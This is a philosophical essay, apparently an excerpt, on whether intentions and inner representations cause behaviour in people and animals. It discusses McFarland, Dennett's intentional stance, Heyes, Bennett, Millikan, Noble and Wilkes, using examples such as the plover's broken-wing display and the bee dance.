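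By 1989 McFarland had extended the criticism to people. In *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, Noble (2022) remembers him as very sceptical that intentions matter at all. If Noble understood him correctly, McFarland thought of intentions as feelings that need not influence what we do. On this view, Ann may have got out of her chair because she was thirsty, bored and stiff from sitting, and her feeling that she intended to get a coffee may only have accompanied the result. A child in the back seat with a toy steering wheel may feel that they are driving the car, so feeling in control doesn't prove that one is.

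Appointments are a serious problem for this view. Suppose Ann has agreed to meet a friend at the café at three on Thursday, but the friend messages to move the meeting to the library on Friday. Ann stays at her desk on Thursday, takes a different bus on Friday and brings a book to return. Her thirst, boredom and stiffness don't specify Friday or the library. Something in her brain or her diary had to represent the library on Friday until she got there, even if, as McFarland could say, the message changed her brain, which then produced both the new journey and a new feeling of intending. That would be an outcome representation whether or not she felt anything, and it may guide what she does even if the feeling of intending does nothing.

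### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways to predict what a thing will do without guessing about its feelings. We can use its physical make-up, or what it is designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven. We can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. If that predicts its behaviour well, Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing those beliefs and desires to it. He does not recognise a further difference between really having beliefs and behaving as if one had them.

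Ristau's work on the piping plover shows how attributing intentions to animals can help a biologist. A biologist who thought the broken-wing display was a mere reflex might never have asked what the plover does when an intruder stops following. Okasha reports Ristau's argument that only a desire to lead the intruder away accounts for the precision and timing of the display.

A plover doesn't seem to need to represent an intruder's departure in order to regain the intruder's attention. It could follow a rule to flutter away from its young while the intruder approaches, and to move closer and flutter harder if the intruder turns back. A harder test would use an intruder that ignores injured birds but follows some other lure that the plover can provide. A plover guided by whether the intruder leaves might learn to switch to the lure, while one that only had the rule would keep fluttering.

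In *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, Heyes (1987) stresses that, for Dennett, an account in terms of beliefs and desires describes behaviour but does not explain it. Such an account works like an engineer's specification, which lists what information a device must be able to receive, store and use, and leaves others to work out how. If Dennett is right, the plover's success in Ristau's test would show what its brain has to achieve, but not that a desire causes the display.

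Heyes also asks what this language adds to ordinary talk of functions. A biologist can say that the display serves to draw predators away from the young without mentioning what the plover wants. One possible answer is that beliefs can be false. If someone secretly removes the young, a plover that believes they are still there should keep displaying. We can't predict this from the display's function alone. We also need to know what information the bird has, although we could describe that information without calling it a belief.

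Her most practical complaint is that Dennett gives no workable rule for when to use the intentional stance. Bees remove dead bees from the hive because they respond to oleic acid, a chemical that the corpse gives off. We could also say that they recognise a corpse, believe it is a health hazard and want to avoid their own destruction, but Dennett agrees that the chemical explanation is better. Yet his guidelines are to take the stance towards anything that a process of selection has shaped, which would include the bees, and to avoid it whenever a more basic explanation is available, which would exclude them. He also rejects the stance for complex behaviour that animals learn in the laboratory, even though selection shapes this behaviour too and simpler explanations of it are often hard to find.

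Familiar words can also lead researchers to overlook differences between animals and people. Heyes recalls old experiments in which people had to build a pendulum and were slow to realise that they could use pliers as the weight. They managed it quickly when the experimenter labelled the pliers "HEAVY OBJECT". She suggests that the clumsy technical vocabulary of animal psychology may work like that label, reminding researchers that an animal has poor eyesight, a good nose and no hands. Without that reminder, psychologists had come to assume that even nearly blind rodents learn from one another by watching.

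In *Intentionality*, Allen (2001) thinks Heyes may be too harsh on Dennett, who did suggest specific experiments. He also rejects the idea that scientists need an exact definition before they start. Early chemists would have prejudged the nature of gold if they had defined it by its colour and density. Biologists could likewise start with behaviour that looks purposeful and revise their categories as they learn how it works. This is a good defence of starting with the intentional stance, but the finished explanation may not mention desires at all.

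A commenter on *grokking the intentional stance*, writing about artificial intelligence, asks why the stance works when it does. If being an agent just means being predictable by taking the stance, we still need to know what makes the system predictable. Gallagher (2024), in *Intentions and Representations*, finds a later answer in Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns", according to which representations are real enough if they are useful in scientific explanations. Okasha adds that if something behaved in every respect as if it had intentions, no experiment on its behaviour could show that it lacked them.

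That is true by definition, but researchers can study more than behaviour. Anyone who opened the two imaginary carts that took the same path to a lamp would see that one has crossed wires and the other has a map. Dennett may be right that attributing a desire to both carts is equally useful while the lamp is on, but a stored destination steers only the cart with the map.

### Purposes that animals could have

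Bennett wanted to keep explanations in terms of belief and desire but thought Dennett had made them look too easy. In *Cognitive ethology* (Bennett, 1983), another commentary on Dennett's paper, he complained that without a theory the intentional stance was only "a kind of dim poetry".

Bennett's own theory starts with the generalisation that, roughly, an animal has food as its goal if it does whatever would get it food whenever it has the information that doing so would work. The information is essential because Bennett could decide to feed an animal if and only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, but the animal wouldn't do this unless he somehow let it know. He calls taking in such information "registration", and treats belief as a more sophisticated form of it.

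Suppose an animal seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards. Bennett would first look for a simpler generalisation, such as that one particular smell always produces one particular set of muscle movements. If that covers every case, we should not credit the animal with the goal, whether it was born with the reaction or learned it. We can test this by varying the evidence, so that the animal sometimes sees or hears a leopard without smelling it, and by varying the means of escape, so that climbing works on one occasion and lying still on another. If the animal keeps doing things that tend to save it from leopards, and no simple link between stimulus and movement covers them all, we may credit it with the goal.

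Animals could meet this standard without language. The standard also gives a way to decide what a goal is about. If a monkey's call always sends its companions up trees, we have no reason to think it wants anything more. If it calls whenever there is a leopard, and the useful response varies between climbing, hiding and keeping still, then the idea of a leopard nearby unites the cases. Even so, the monkey may only want its companions to do something suitable. Bennett thought it would be hard to show that the monkey wants them to believe there is a leopard.

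Jonathan Bennett's *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* argues that explanations of behaviour by intentions are genuine but not causal. Descartes had said that we should credit a creature with thoughts only if its body could not have produced its behaviour without them. Antoine Arnauld warned him that people would find it incredible that light reflected from a wolf could make a sheep run by acting on fibres in its eye and brain, without the help of a soul. Bennett thinks we now know enough about brains to find this believable. If physical causes are sufficient for everything the sheep does, a separate mental cause would contribute nothing.

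He therefore looks for something that beliefs and desires can explain and physical causes can't. For example, a physiologist who knows the state of an animal's brain in almost perfect detail might predict that, when it faces a predator, it will run to a tree and make climbing movements. Because this prediction is only approximate, the physiologist can't tell whether the animal will grip the bark tightly enough to get away. Someone who knows only that the animal wants to escape can see a pattern the physiologist misses, which is that it will do something likely to save it. But that person misses the pattern in its movements, and can't tell whether it will climb, swim or lie still.

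This is a good argument for keeping both kinds of explanation, but it doesn't show that explanations about wanting aren't causal. Bennett supposes that all the things an animal does to get food may have no significant neural factor in common, but whether they do is an empirical question. In the maze-solving network, changing one activation often sent the network to a different part of the maze, by whatever moves led there. That activation was a physical state, and it was the factor those moves had in common. If an animal's brain contains a similar state for food, an explanation that cites the animal's goal may name a physical cause.

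In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan begins with purposes that require no thought. She imagines a mouse running across her kitchen floor. It is running away from a cat, and also towards a waiting broom, the clock and London. A scientist would describe it only as running away from the cat, because escaping predators is what helped its ancestors survive. Millikan argues that every description of behaviour depends on such assumptions about biological purpose, even if the person giving it doesn't notice. Biologists therefore can't avoid attributing purposes to animals, but an animal needn't have these purposes in mind. Blinking, for example, serves to keep sand out of the eye even when the animal isn't thinking about sand.

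For Millikan, an intentional purpose is a biological purpose that an animal achieves by making and using inner representations. Her model is the honeybee's dance, whose angle and form vary with the location of nectar. Other bees read the dance and fly to the nectar. The dance is outside the bees that use it, so it isn't a thought. But if an organism produced a map like this inside itself and used it to get somewhere, Millikan would call this a primitive form of cognition.

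It would still be a long way from Ann's reasoning. The dance indicates where nectar is and directs bees there, and it can't do one without the other. Ann can believe the café is open and do nothing about it, or want coffee and have no idea where to get any. She has to combine the belief with the desire before she acts. The dance also can't express that a place has no nectar. Millikan thinks many animals may have representations of this simpler kind. When a cell in a frog's eye responds to a fly, it would be a mistake to translate the signal as either "there's a fly here" or "snap here now", since each sentence implies distinctions the frog may be unable to make.

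Millikan's account is useful because it doesn't make us choose between human intentions and no representation at all. It is weaker as an account of causes, because biological purposes depend on history. A perfect copy of Amos, assembled by accident a minute ago, would run from the cat in the same way, although it had no ancestors and so no biological purposes. Something about Amos's present state must therefore cause his behaviour. Inner representations could do that, but a map that makes a frog snap or a bee fly need not represent the result of snapping or flying. Some of her intentional purposes may therefore involve no representation of an outcome.

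### Nerve impulses and intentions

In 1967 the physiologist Noble criticised Charles Taylor's defence of explanation by goals because it seemed to allow behaviour to differ without any difference in the nervous system. Taylor replied that his view didn't require this. Every piece of behaviour could have its own neural state, but a pattern that explained anything might appear only in the series of behaviours.

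Suppose Ann gets to work by bus one morning, by bicycle another and on foot a third. Different neural events produce each journey, and a list of those events might look disordered. But the pattern in her behaviour is obvious, because she was going to work each time. Noble found this reply very interesting, and concluded that experiments alone couldn't decide whether explanations by goals were valid.

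Noble thought intentionality was responsible for our actions, but he and Wilkes agreed in the 1989 debate that intentions can't cause behaviour in the way that nerve impulses cause muscles to move. If we traced the impulses from Ann's legs back into her brain, we wouldn't find an intention that triggered the first one.

His teacher J. Z. Young had made a similar point about levels. Young discovered the squid's giant nerve fibre, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used to work out how nerve impulses travel. When they won the Nobel Prize, Young remarked that this was a bit like giving a prize to the typewriter instead of the author. The fibre exists because it helps squid escape quickly from predators, which we cannot learn by analysing the impulse alone.

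Wilkes had further reasons for doubting that intentions are causes. According to Gallagher, she thought that neural processes might make up an intention but would not cause it or interact with it. She compared this with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg that won't go into a round hole, where describing every molecule in the peg would be the wrong kind of explanation. Similarly, if Flora flounces out of a party, we want to know what she thought and wanted, and an account of her neurons would not answer our question.

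The peg seems to me to count against Wilkes's conclusion, however.

A square peg's squareness is an arrangement of molecules, but it still keeps the peg out of a round hole, and if we sand off the corners, the peg goes in. Similarly, if neural events make up Ann's intention and those events move her legs, then her intention moves her legs too, without having to act on the neurons from outside.

Gallagher mentions James Woodward's view of causation, which supports this. Woodward counts anything as a cause if changing it would change the result, whatever its size or composition. Gallagher thinks this view might have appealed to Wilkes, who wrote that we call things causes partly because "we can juggle and manipulate them". By Woodward's standard, Ann's intention to meet her friend caused her journey if changing the intention would have changed the journey. Noble can still be right that an intention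 isn't a separate event that sets off nerve impulses.

Wilkes also pointed out that intentions are hard to count. John Wilkes Booth intended to kill Lincoln, but presumably he also intended to shoot him, to fire a gun, to pull the trigger and to crook his finger. It isn't clear which of these is "the" intention behind what he did, but it helps to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. If the gun had jammed and Booth had reached for a knife, the intention to kill would have controlled more of his behaviour than the intention to pull the trigger.

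She suspected that scientific explanations without intentions would mostly turn out better, and that scientists should keep the concept of intention only if some behaviour was impossible, or at least very awkward, to explain without it. She saw little conflict in everyday life, because people who ask about Flora's reasons and people who ask about her neurons usually want to know different things.

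### What language presupposes

Montefiore defends intentions by appealing to their role in meaningful language. If a stranger by a river calls out "The bridge is closed", we take them to be trying to tell us something, but we may learn nothing about the bridge from a parrot making the same sounds. The difference seems to lie in what the speaker meant to do.

Montefiore and Noble ask what significance, if any, it has that people seem unable to argue or even think without relying on their own intentions. They give the opening sentence of their introduction as an example, since it says what they intend the book to provide.

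Montefiore's argument may show less about causes than Montefiore hoped. We might be unable to do without a concept and still be wrong about how the thing it refers to works. The stranger's call could be meaningful because they intended to warn us, even if fear and habit caused them to call out at that moment. The argument makes it hard to deny that people have intentions, but it doesn't establish how much those intentions control behaviour.

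The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language can't have beliefs. As Allen explains, Davidson thought that having a belief requires the concept of belief, which in turn requires the ability to interpret what others say. Other philosophers object that our words don't fit what animals think. If a dog barks up a tree, saying "it believes there is a squirrel up there" may imply too much, since the dog doesn't know that squirrels are related to rats. Allen replies that we can find out which differences a dog notices and then say which implications of "squirrel" don't apply. Needing a longer description is no reason to think the dog has no belief.

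### What McFarland held

How these arguments bear on McFarland depends on whether he thought that intentions don't exist or that they don't control behaviour. Okasha favours the first, more radical reading of the 1989 chapters, and suggests that McFarland saw no way to reconcile talk of beliefs and desires with neuroscience. Okasha likens this to the eliminative materialism of Paul Churchland, who held that our everyday psychology is a mistaken theory, so beliefs and desires have no place in a scientific account of the mind. Heyes finds eliminativism a curious position for philosophers who take evolution seriously, because natural selection seems unlikely to have left us with a way of understanding one another that regularly misleads us.

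Noble's recollection suggests instead that intentions exist as feelings but may not influence behaviour. Noble was there, but he was writing more than 30 years later and wasn't certain he had understood McFarland.

Like his 1995 paper with Lanz, McFarland's 2008 book, *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, is hard to reconcile with a blanket denial of representation. In it he distinguishes realism about belief from functionalism. A functionalist will credit a system with a belief that is only implicit in how the system works. On this view, the robot watchman could "believe" that its battery is low simply because it heads for the dock when the charge runs down. A realist requires an explicit representation, which we could in principle identify apart from its role in the system. McFarland reserved the word "cognitive" for processes that manipulate explicit representations.

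McFarland's book appears to accept that people have explicit beliefs, since they can state much of what they know. He concluded that we can't yet tell whether animals, including his dog Border, have them too. This suggests that he didn't reject mental representations altogether, since he would then have had no need to wait for more evidence.

McFarland remained doubtful about conscious motives, even in people. The physiologist Michel Cabanac had paid people to endure discomfort and had studied how much they would pay for sandwiches they found tastier. Cabanac assumed that such trade-offs with money must have a conscious component. McFarland thought this was unclear, because an unconscious process might produce the same trade-offs.

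McFarland therefore seems to have consistently doubted that intentions control what we do, but to have accepted by 1995 that representations could exist. He may have denied their existence in 1989 and later changed his mind. His argument from trade-offs never required that denial, because treating a represented outcome as one motivational input among many implies that represented outcomes exist.

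### Arguing against intentions

McFarland wrote three chapters of the 1989 book, apparently to convince people that intentions don't control behaviour. If he was right, it seems he can't have written them for that reason. His opponents could say that he was acting on an intention, which he denied anyone does.

This objection has some force against an eliminativist. To assert something is normally to express a belief and to intend others to understand it, so a person who asserts that there are no beliefs or intentions needs another account of what they are doing. But the objection doesn't prove them wrong, because the soundness of an argument depends on its premises and logic, not on why someone wrote it down.

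If McFarland only denied that intentions are in control, he has a better reply. A report of an intention can be true without naming the cause that controlled the action. Suppose a man says he is going out to buy milk. He does intend to buy milk, and he comes home with some. But he also wanted to get away from a quarrel, and he would have gone out even if there had been a full bottle in the fridge. His report was true, although he left because of the quarrel. In the same way, McFarland could truthfully say that he wrote to convince his readers, even if professional rivalry, an editor's deadline and the pleasure of arguing kept him writing.

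The reply shows that McFarland didn't contradict himself, but it is less convincing as an account of how anyone writes a chapter. A deadline can explain why an author writes on a given morning, but not why the sentences support one conclusion rather than its opposite. If McFarland had changed his mind halfway through, he would have used different examples, answered different objections and probably cut some pages he had already written. Changing the intended conclusion would have reorganised many separate actions, as the intervention test requires.

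McFarland's work on robots suggests another answer. Robots can gather pucks into clusters by responding to the results of their earlier actions, and perhaps each sentence an author writes similarly prompts the next. That may well describe some writing. But an author working towards a conclusion that isn't yet on the page needs a reminder of it, even if only a note pinned above the desk. On Lanz and McFarland's own account, such a note would be a representation, because it carries information and the author uses it.
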